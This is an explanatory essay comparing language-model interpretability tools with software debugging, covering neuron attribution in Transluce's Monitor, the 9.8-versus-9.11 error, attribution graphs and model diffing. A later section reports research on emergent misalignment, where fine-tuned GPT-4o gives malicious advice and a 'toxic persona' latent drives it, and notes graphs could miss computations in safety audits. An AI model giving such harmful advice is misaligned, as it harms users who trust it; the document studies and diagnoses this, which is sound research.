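Reproducing the failure is usually easy, apart from small rounding differences between batches. Inspecting the internal values is much harder, because Llama-3.1-8B has hundreds of thousands of neurons, while the sorting function has only a few variables. A debugger for the model therefore has to show a selection of neurons rather than all of them.

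### LM-Debugger and Transformer Debugger

*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) presented an early tool of this kind for GPT-2. The tool converts the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream into token scores, the same way the model converts its final vector. The scores show which words the neuron promotes. For each layer, the tool lists the most probable next words before and after the MLP, along with the ten neurons that contribute most. Users can switch neurons on or off, or search for neurons that promote a particular word.

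For the text "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top candidates were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for neurons associated with software terms and switched on two of them. The top candidates became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". This is an effective way to change the answer, but it doesn't explain why "nurse" was a top candidate, because the researchers picked the neurons to produce the answer they wanted, not for their role in the original answer.

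OpenAI's *Transformer Debugger* is closer to a diagnostic tool. OpenAI released it in March 2024 (InfoQ, *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool*, 2024). A user can ask why a model produced one token rather than another, and the tool finds the neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder latents that contributed to the result. It shows automatically generated descriptions of these components and lets the user change the components' values during a run. OpenAI built it for small models and demonstrated it on the smallest GPT-2.

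### How Monitor selects what to show

In October 2024 Kevin Meng and colleagues at Transluce released Monitor, which applies the same idea to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that people used in practice. Monitor labels neurons with the automated descriptions that Choi and colleagues published at the same time. The user chats with the model, selects part of the conversation, and sees a ranked list of neurons. Monitor can rank them by activation, which shows how strongly each neuron responded, or by attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to a chosen output token.

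Ranking neurons by activation shows which ones respond most to the text, but ranking them by attribution is a better guide to which ones caused the answer. The two rankings can differ considerably. A neuron for French may be very active in a French conversation without affecting whether the model gives the right date for a battle. Another neuron may be only slightly active but push the model strongly toward the wrong year.

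Even a ranked list can be long, so Monitor also has an "AI linter". A software linter checks source code for suspicious passages, such as a variable that is set but never used. Monitor's linter groups neurons with related descriptions and highlights the groups that seem out of place in the conversation. The name is slightly misleading because a software linter usually applies fixed rules to code that isn't running, while Monitor's linter examines a single run and has no fixed rules for what is out of place.

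The linter can help only with errors that involve an unexpected concept. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake using neurons for arithmetic, no concept looks out of place. Monitor also lists only neurons, so a fault in an attention head would appear only through the neurons it affects.

To test a hypothesis, the user types a concept, such as "Bible verses". Monitor finds neurons whose descriptions match it and strengthens them or sets them to zero. This is called steering, and it is similar to changing a variable in a debugger. The typed concept works like the variable's name, except that it selects hundreds of neurons instead of one value.

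### Estimating a neuron's contribution

Let e be a neuron's activation at one token and z the log-probability of the output token that the user wants to explain. Monitor calculates the neuron's attribution as

e · ∂z/∂e

The derivative ∂z/∂e is the rate at which z changes when the activation changes slightly. Setting the neuron to zero changes the activation by −e. If z kept changing at the same rate all the way down, it would change by −e · ∂z/∂e, so

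z(e) − z(0) ≈ e · ∂z/∂e

The attribution is therefore a prediction of how much log-probability the output token would lose if someone set the neuron to zero. For example, if the activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the attribution is 0.6. A loss of 0.6 would reduce a probability of 60% to about 33%. A negative attribution means the neuron makes the output token less likely.

This estimate is faster than setting each of Llama's neurons to zero in turn, which would take 458,752 runs for a single token. Backpropagation, which training uses to calculate how each weight affects the error, produces the derivatives for all neurons at once, using only as much compute as a few runs.

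The estimate is good for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose a model prefers one of two tokens only because of a single neuron, which raises that token's score by 6 and so gives it a probability of 99.75%. Setting the neuron to zero would make the two tokens equally likely, a loss of 0.69 in log-probability. The formula predicts a loss of only 0.015, because small changes in the score hardly affect a probability so close to 100%. The neuron would therefore have an attribution close to zero, even though the model's preference depends entirely on it.

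There are more accurate versions of this method. Integrated gradients averages the derivative at several points between a reference value, such as zero, and the real activation. This would give nearly the right answer in the example, but each point requires another backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten points. They also tested RelP, which needs only one backward pass because it treats parts of the model's nonlinear functions as constants. RelP was better at finding the neurons that mattered in almost every setting they tried.

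Any version of attribution can help a user choose which neurons to change, but the user learns the effect only by running the model again with those neurons changed. Attributions describe neurons one at a time, whereas Monitor sets hundreds to zero together. If two neurons can each produce the same effect, removing either one changes little, but removing both may change the answer.

### Why Llama might say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11

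In their best-known example, Meng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and it incorrectly answered 9.11. When they ranked neurons by activation, the linter highlighted clusters about September 11th and gravity. When they ranked them by attribution instead, a cluster about Bible verses appeared.

These clusters suggest that the model may be treating the numbers as dates or as chapter-and-verse references. September 11th comes after September 8th, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so 9.11 would count as "bigger" in both cases. Meng and colleagues typed these concepts into Monitor and had it set 500 neurons to zero for each. The model then answered correctly that 9.8 is bigger.

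Gravity fits this explanation poorly. Objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, which explains the association with gravity but gives no reason to think 9.11 is larger. The linter also produced a cluster about climbing, which is irrelevant to the question. A cluster is therefore only a suggestion, even when the linter correctly flags a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation.

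A single corrected answer is weak evidence, because a user can keep trying concepts until one works. If an irrelevant change reverses a close decision 10% of the time, ten such changes have a 65% chance of producing at least one apparent fix. To guard against this, Meng and colleagues tested the changes on 1,280 number comparisons.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
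| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Neurons for Bible verses | 76% |
| Neurons for all three concepts | 77% or 79% |

Their write-up gives two values for the last row, 0.79 in one place and 77% in another. The difference is about 26 of the 1,280 comparisons and doesn't affect the conclusion that turning off the neurons for September 11th and gravity added little once the neurons for Bible verses were off. The margin of error on each percentage is about two points.

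The increase from 55% to 76% corresponds to about 270 more correct answers, which is far too many to be chance. The unmodified model did little better than guessing, which would get about 50% right. But the modified model still got almost a quarter of the comparisons wrong, so the neurons for Bible verses can't be the whole explanation.

### Other explanations for the improvement

In the abstract of a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presents Monitor as a way to understand why language models make this mistake. The test supports the narrower claim that setting this group of neurons to zero makes Llama-3.1-8B better at comparing such numbers. Meng and colleagues themselves suggest two other explanations.

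One is general distraction, meaning that the neurons may add irrelevant information that interferes with the comparison without making the model treat the numbers as verses. In that case, removing some other active but irrelevant concept could help just as much. The test with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because most randomly chosen neurons are probably only weakly active on a question about decimals. Tigges and colleagues' model barely got worse without its weakest expert neurons, so setting 500 random neurons to zero may change very little, whatever caused the mistake. A stricter test would switch off neurons that are equally active on these questions but belong to an unrelated concept.

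The other explanation is that the neurons are polysemantic. A neuron described as responding to Bible verses may also help to compare numbers, and that second role may be the one that matters. This is a realistic worry because some of the "bible" neurons responded to unrelated texts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes it somewhat less serious by showing that the strongest neuron activations are about as interpretable as the features researchers obtain by training a separate network. But this doesn't help with neurons that influence the answer through weak activations, which descriptions cover poorly. Some neurons in a group of 500 will also match the typed concept less well than the best ones do.

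Selecting neurons by description has another problem: most descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not how it affects the output. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Transluce system that takes both into account. The researchers often found neurons that respond to similar parts of a text but push the output in opposite directions. On questions about state capitals, a standard clustering method produced 16 groups in which 14% of the pairs had opposite effects. If the neurons for Bible verses are similarly mixed, switching all of them off removes some that favoured the right answer, so the 76% might understate what a more careful selection could achieve.

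A user can also overfit a method, which means adjusting it so closely to its test cases that it works less well elsewhere. They can adjust the concept, the number of neurons and the tokens at which to change them. If they choose the settings that score best on a set of comparisons, the same comparisons can't show how well the change works in general.

Further comparisons could distinguish between these explanations. No book of the Bible has a chapter 200, so if the model mistakes numbers for verses, it should make fewer errors comparing 200.8 and 200.11 than 9.8 and 9.11, and switching off the same neurons should help less. If the neurons instead help to compare numbers of any kind, the error rate and the improvement should be about the same for both pairs. Zeller expects a diagnosis to lead to predictions of this kind.

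### A second diagnosis of the same mistake

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied the same mistake in the same model and located it elsewhere. Sandoval found that the mistake depends on the prompt's format. Llama gave the wrong answer in its usual chat format and in a question-and-answer format, but the right one in a simpler format.

Sandoval then recorded internal values while the model processed the simple format and inserted them into a run with a format that failed. Replacing the output of a whole layer produced gibberish. Replacing only the output of the attention part of layer 10 corrected the answer, while the same change in layer 9 or 11 didn't. Inserting values from a failing run into a run with the simple format caused the mistake. According to Sandoval, any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered attention heads were enough to correct the answer, and no combination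 of odd-numbered heads had any effect.

Sandoval also tried to correct the mistake by moving the activations of eight neurons toward their values in the simple format, but this didn't help. These were the neurons in layers 7 to 15 whose activation rose most in the failing format. The failure doesn't contradict Meng and colleagues, who changed far more neurons and chose them by description.

Sandoval's evidence is weaker than its statistics suggest. The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but every trial uses the same pair of numbers and always chooses the most probable token, so together they amount to little more than one trial. Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers. The model compared three of them correctly even in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked on only one of the other two. The main text lists the question-and-answer format as failing, but the appendix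 gives a prompt in that format as the example that works. The result about even-numbered heads is also surprising because a transformer's architecture doesn't treat even and odd heads differently. Other researchers would need to replicate that result before anyone relies on it.

The model got three pairs right, including 8.7 and 8.12, which look just as much like Bible verses as 9.8 and 9.11 do. If the model's only problem were that it reads decimals as verses, it should have failed on that pair too. Sandoval also mentions a simpler explanation from Levy and Geva (2025), who found that language models represent numbers by their individual digits and not by their value. A model that does this could misjudge 9.11 without any influence from the Bible.

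The two diagnoses could both be partly right. Attention in layer 10 might carry information about the prompt's format to later layers, where it makes neurons for Bible verses more active. An answer depends on a long chain of calculations, and changing any one of several steps can reverse it. In the sorting program, likewise, either changing the size or shortening the loop produces "11 14". A programmer can tell which change is the proper fix because each variable has a defined purpose.

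### Comparing the repair with a software fix

Monitor lets a user check Zeller's second condition within minutes by changing the neurons and running the model once more to see whether the failure disappears. The first condition, that the value must be incorrect, is much harder to check. In the sorting program, size should be 2 because the user entered two numbers. But a neuron for Bible verses has no such correct value when Llama reads "9.11", so setting it to zero is only a convenient choice.

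A programmer can also explain why the change to line 36 works. The original line uses a count that includes the program's own name along with the numbers, so the count is always one too high. Anyone who reads the corrected line can see that it will work for any list of numbers. No comparable line of code explains why Meng and colleagues' change works. Its success rate on 1,280 comparisons gives some idea of how well it would do on similar ones, but doesn't explain why it fails in some cases.

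Setting the neurons to zero is therefore closer to a workaround. Zeller accepts workarounds when a proper fix is impossible or too risky, as long as programmers mark them as temporary. Workarounds also need regression tests, which check that a change hasn't damaged anything that used to work. A sensible test here would ask Llama about Bible verses, since switching off the neurons permanently might correct its errors with decimals but damage its knowledge of scripture.

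Some experiments on neurons come closer to the software standard. Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. One neuron was described as responding to the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25. For most questions, changing this neuron alone could make the model name the state, such as Texas, instead of the capital.

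This result is more informative than a changed answer to one question. Arora and colleagues gradually changed a single neuron, and the new answer was what we would expect if the model had identified the state but failed to get from there to its capital. The experiment supports an explanation of how the model answers these questions correctly, but it doesn't fix a wrong answer.

### What the debugger workflow adds

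The comparison with debuggers is most useful for describing how people work with the tool. A researcher who starts from a reproducible wrong answer has something definite to explain. The researcher can then get a hypothesis from the linter with almost no effort and test it immediately. Without such a tool, the researcher would have to write hooks, search a database of descriptions and run the model by hand, which few people would do to test a hunch about Bible verses.

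A user can also check where a suggestion came from by going from a cluster's name to its neurons, then to their descriptions and the excerpts those descriptions are based on. If the excerpts for "Bible verses" included football scores and software version numbers, the user would know that the cluster's name is too narrow. Programmers similarly follow an alert to a trace and then to the log line that explains it.

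One user reported a second success in a comment on Transluce's founding announcement. Llama answered zero when asked how many "rs" there are in "berry". Monitor showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities; "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, which would explain this. After the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. The user had previously tried to debug letter counting with sparse autoencoders, without success.

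This is an anecdote about one word, and the comment doesn't say how many other clusters the user tried or whether the change helped with other words. But the hypothesis is easy to test without changing any neurons. If the model confuses the letter with the currency, it should do better when asked how often "the letter r" occurs in "berry". A debugger can be useful even if it only helps the user write a better prompt.

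### Monitor since 2024

Transluce published Monitor's code under an open-source licence a week after the launch, in a collection called *observatory* (2024). According to its instructions, running Monitor requires access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so people who use it to inspect an open model still depend on closed ones. Transluce last updated the code in March 2026, and its more recent work is mostly in other projects.

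Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a similar interface, but the company withdrew the interface and the service behind it in February 2026. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, still lets users explore and steer several models.

Transluce has since automated more of the interpretation. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that profiles employers, describes Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders, which translate a model's internal state into a short list of concepts and use the list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. ADAG keeps Monitor's neurons and many of its methods, but also identifies how the neurons influence one another. A list of active concepts can't show that influence, just as a list of variables can't show the order in which a program used them.

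## Tracing the steps behind an output

Switching neurons off can show that they matter to an answer, but not how one step led to the next. Programmers use a trace to see the order of a program's steps.

### What a software trace records

When one function calls another, the computer records where to resume afterward in a list called the call stack. It removes that entry when the called function finishes. If the program crashes, a debugger prints the remaining entries, which are the calls still in progress, as a stack trace. In Zeller's sorting program, a trace taken inside the sorting function would show that function and, below it, line 36, where it was called.

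Unlike a stack trace, a distributed trace includes functions that have already finished, because the record of each operation, called a span, remains after the operation ends. Each span also contains the identifier of the span that started it, so software can rebuild the whole tree of calls.

Both kinds of trace record events exactly, but only where the software is instrumented. If a span shows that the payment service called the database, the call happened. A service without instrumentation leaves no span, so its work appears only as an unexplained delay in the service that called it.

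### Building an attribution graph

The closest neural network counterpart to a software trace is the attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features contributed to one output token on one prompt and how they affected each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build these graphs.

They start by replacing the MLP layers, whose neurons are hard to label, with a substitute called a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

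a^ℓ = σ(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. As in a sparse autoencoder, σ sets most values to zero and training penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.

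The substitute makes errors that build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. With these error terms, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also notes. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) and the scaling factors between layers at their values in the original run.

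After that, the input to every feature is a simple sum. A feature s contributes to a later feature t the amount

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) combines all the direct paths from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is then 2. If the only other edges into the "Austin" feature are 1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3. Like Monitor's attribution, this multiplies an activation by a derivative, but here the result is exact for the substitute, because everything between the two features is linear.

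The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible output tokens and the error terms. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a path backward stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which parts to keep, the method ignores the edges' signs and rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. A node's influence on the output is then the product of the edges along a path, summed over all paths. For example, if "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 50% of the input to the output token, that path gives "Texas" an influence of 20%. In matrix form, with A now standing for the rescaled edges, the sum over all paths is

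B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Finally, a researcher reads examples of text that activate each remaining feature, labels the feature, and groups similar features into supernodes. In one prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one because the task was to complete an acronym and only the initial D mattered.

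### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

The graph contains a path for each possibility. On one path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". On the other, direct edges connect Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in the original model. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports similar tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

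| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Suppress "Texas" | The model answers "Albany", the capital of New York |
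| Gemma 2 2B | Suppress "capital" | The model answers "Texas" |

The features for California came from a second graph, for the same question about Oakland. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated this swap on Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set those of the California features to 10 times their original value, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and the probability of "Sacramento", which had not been among the five most likely words, rose to 30%.

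Swapping the Texas features for California ones is limited evidence that the model used the Texas features to answer the original question, because strongly activating California features might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that had answered from memory. Suppressing the Texas features without activating others is better evidence that the answer depended on them, and the resulting answer, "Albany", suggests that the model was still computing a state capital.

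The changes are also drastic. Multiplying a feature by 0 would switch it off, but Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative factors, such as −4, to change an answer, probably because their features capture only part of the mechanism. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Some of the predicted effects are almost guaranteed, since the experiment uses the same weights and fixed attention patterns that determined the edges. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the experiment mainly tests what happens to C and to the answer.

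The experiments therefore support the claim that an intermediate Texas step influences the answer, but they don't establish how much that step contributes compared with the shortcut.

### How complete the graphs are

Without error terms, the substitute model often gives a different answer from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their best transcoder, the substitute chose the same token as the original in 50% of cases. That transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the one used on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

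Adding the error terms makes the outputs match, so two common scores instead measure how much of the graph bypasses those terms. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, averaged across nodes and weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that never passes through an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on the same 100 prompts, and the best reached 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement.

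The large gap between the two scores is unsurprising, because small omissions compound along a path. If features explain 90% of the input at each of five steps, they explain only 59% of the whole path. Neither score measures whether the features have the right labels or whether the original model works the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the last question separately by switching off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and comparing the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The correlation was 0.72, though part of this agreement probably comes from the direct effects that the method almost guarantees. They also made the same change in the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The responses diverged considerably over further layers, so short stretches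 of a graph are more reliable than long ones.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Few programmers would accept a debugger that printed a useful stack trace for only one crash in four. Some failures are easy to spot, though. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so a user could tell that the graph didn't explain the refusal.

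### The open-source tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic fellows, wrote the library, circuit-tracer. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a website where anyone can enter a prompt, explore the resulting graph, label its features and share it. The site initially produced graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. According to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June.

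In August 2025, Neuronpedia began letting users change features from the graph page, so they can test a hypothesis without writing code. It also added Qwen3-4B, with prompts of up to 64 tokens. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a version of the library that works with any Hugging Face Transformers model, once someone has written a short file that maps the names of the model's parts.

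Each model still needs its own transcoders, and training them can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Neuronpedia has run circuit tracing on faster software since August 2026. Lin (2026) says in *Introducing: interp-engine* that this software lets Neuronpedia host larger models and accept longer texts.

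Long texts are a serious problem for this method. Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000, and a table of each one's effect on every other would have about 55 billion entries. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the size of its graphs by tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential features. Each graph also explains just one output token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs. A stack trace, by contrast, takes almost no computation to produce.

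### Choosing what to leave out

A large program may have thousands of functions, but its stack trace is short because only a few dozen are usually in progress when it crashes. In a transformer, every attention head and nearly every neuron computes something for every token, although mixture-of-experts models skip most of their experts. Anyone tracing an output therefore has to decide which contributions are too small to include.

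That decision changes the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph to different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are simpler still, because researchers leave out parts they consider boring. In a graph for an addition problem, for example, many features only indicate that the text is about mathematics. The model needs them, but they don't explain how it found the sum.

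The graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to say it can't answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model recognises a name and then invents a fact about that person, the cause may be that a "can't answer" feature was inactive. Software traces have a similar gap, since a security check that never ran leaves no span. But a programmer can read the source code and see that the check should have run.

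### Estimated effects in a substitute model

A distributed trace records whether one service called another, while an edge in an attribution graph has a strength that depends on the transcoder. Two correct stack traces of the same crash would list the same calls, but two transcoders can give different paths for the same prompt. On a prompt that asks for Denmark by analogy ("Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:"), a transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a path with seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer. On a prompt of this type, the average path length was 3.7 for the per-layer version and 2.3 for the cross-layer version.

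The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide something the original model does, such as repeatedly strengthening a signal that would otherwise fade. This is like rewriting a confusing program more clearly, adding corrections until both versions give the same result for one input, and then tracing the new version. The trace would be accurate for the new version but only suggestive of how the original works.

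*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in the later layers of the models it studied, more than half of the transcoder activations came from features that closely match a single neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs and responded to small changes in the input differently from the real MLP. A path built from such features may reflect the transcoder more than the model.

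One solution is to use the model's own neurons as nodes. Arora and colleagues reproduced several findings from the transcoder graphs this way. Their later system, ADAG, leaves the run that produces the answer unchanged and simplifies only the backward calculation of the effects. Its nodes are therefore values the model computed, but its edges are still linear estimates. One disadvantage of neurons is that their replacement scores are lower than those of Google's Gemma Scope transcoders at practical graph sizes.

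### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Fixing the attention patterns means that a graph can show which information moved between tokens, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

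The omission is worse when the model uses attention to choose an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B when asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. The graph links the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. A distributed trace can have the same weakness if it shows which of ten servers handled a request but not why the system chose that one. Engineers can fix this by adding instrumentation to the component that chooses the server.

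Researchers have begun to do the equivalent. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues presented a method on the Transformer Circuits Thread that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes another method, from the Chinese research group OpenMOSS, which Neuronpedia offers for Qwen3-1.7B. It replaces attention layers with interpretable parts as well, and lists the pairs of features that made one token attend to another. Attention can therefore now be partly traced, though the OpenMOSS method replaces even more of the original model with a substitute.

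### When an approximate trace is good enough

A software engineer could object that this holds the graphs to an unfair standard, since many software tools that engineers rely on every day are approximate too. For example, a sampling profiler estimates where a program spends its time. It interrupts the program at regular intervals, perhaps 100 times a second, and notes the call stack instead of recording every call. If a function appears in 30% of 1,000 samples, it takes up 30% of the running time, give or take about three percentage points.

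The objection is fair about omissions, but profilers and attribution graphs make different kinds of errors. Each stack that a profiler records is real, and taking four times as many samples halves the margin of error. Rerunning an attribution graph on the same prompt, however, reproduces the same mistakes. A larger transcoder reduces the reconstruction error, but Ameisen and colleagues saw signs that their largest transcoders matched the original model's responses to changes slightly less well.

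An approximate trace is good enough when someone uses it to form a hypothesis and then tests that hypothesis on the original model. A wrong hypothesis then wastes some time but does no lasting harm. The trace works better when the explanation depends on a few strong, short paths and few error nodes feed into them. The Dallas example meets most of these conditions.

An attribution graph can't reliably show that something played no part in an answer. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a customer's nationality affected a model's advice about a loan. A graph without a node for nationality proves little, because the influence could lie in the pruned nodes, the error terms or the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that in a safety audit their method would very likely miss an important computation. The bank would learn more by changing the nationality in the prompt and comparing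 the answers.

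## Finding and repairing the cause of a recurring fault

A single wrong answer, such as Llama's answer about 9.8 and 9.11, matters less to a company than a fault that recurs in thousands of conversations. To fix such a fault permanently, developers have to define it, find its cause, change something and check that the change worked.

### What counts as a bug

A bug is a place in the code that makes a program depart from its specification, the description of what it should do. Zeller's sorting program has a one-sentence specification: the output must contain exactly the numbers the user entered, in ascending order. Anyone can check an output against it, and "0 11" fails when the input is 11 and 14. The programmer traced the failure to line 36, changed the line and could then rerun the test.

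Most of a language model's behaviour has no such specification. Developers publish guidelines for their models, but a guideline against flattery doesn't settle whether a particular compliment is a fault. Researchers therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers, and usually have another model apply it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. It didn't count an answer in which the model wished for more power, although OpenAI might not want ChatGPT to give such an answer. The paper used a stricter grader than the study it followed up, so the same answer could be a fault in one paper and acceptable in the other.

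It is also unclear where in a model a bug would be. In Olah's comparison, a model's weights correspond to a compiled binary. The closest thing to source code is then the training data, and training is the compiler. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) likewise treats the data as a program, but concedes that nobody can simply read and debug its instructions. Developers can patch the weights, but the unchanged data may then produce the same fault in the next model. They can instead change the data, but then they have to train again.

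### Comparing a model before and after training

When a fault appears after an update, programmers look at what changed between the two versions. Model diffing applies the same idea to models. Wang and colleagues used it to study emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Other researchers had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues also produced this effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When asked how to make a quick buck, for example, a fine-tuned model might suggest selling counterfeit goods.

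To find out why, they compared the activations of the two versions instead of their weights:

1. Run both models on 44 test questions, and record the activations of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning.
3. Steer with each of the top 1,000 latents and grade the answers. Look for latents that make the original model misaligned when added, and make the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.
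4. Read the texts that activate these latents most strongly.

This left ten latents. The strongest responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Adding it raised the original model's misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Several of the others respond to sarcasm and satire. The researchers argue that GPT-4o had already learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training text. Strengthening one of these characters is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but the character also behaves badly in other situations, so the fault spreads to those too.

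The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Models fine-tuned on bad advice gave wrong answers 61% to 92% of the time on questions that tested factual accuracy, while steering with the toxic persona latent produced no wrong answers. Steering with the sarcasm latents produced some, but no single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model.

This method also differs from a software diff, which lists every change, including unsuspected ones. Wang and colleagues used a known fault to choose both the test questions and the grading. When they ranked the latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone unaware of the fault could therefore have found them by reading 100 descriptions, but would have had no graded behaviour to confirm that these latents were the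 ones that mattered.

### Comparing a good answer with a bad one

Model diffing requires a healthy version of the model and a faulty one, and often only the faulty one is available. It can also pick out latents that didn't cause the fault. For example, fine-tuning a model on bad health advice will probably make its medical latents more active, but so would fine-tuning it on good health advice. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) avoids both problems by comparing two answers from the same model.

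Many faults are intermittent, so if a researcher runs one prompt repeatedly, the model sometimes produces a bad completion C and sometimes a good completion C′. The method looks for latents that favoured C over C′. Let a_t be the activation vector at token t of the prompt, d_i the direction of latent i, and ā the average activation vector over many texts. The product a_t · d_i measures how strongly the latent's direction is present. Suppose a researcher replaces this value with its average, ā · d_i, and checks how the loss L of the completion changes:

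ΔL = L(average value) − L(actual value)

The loss is higher when the completion is less probable. A positive ΔL therefore means that the latent was helping to produce the completion.

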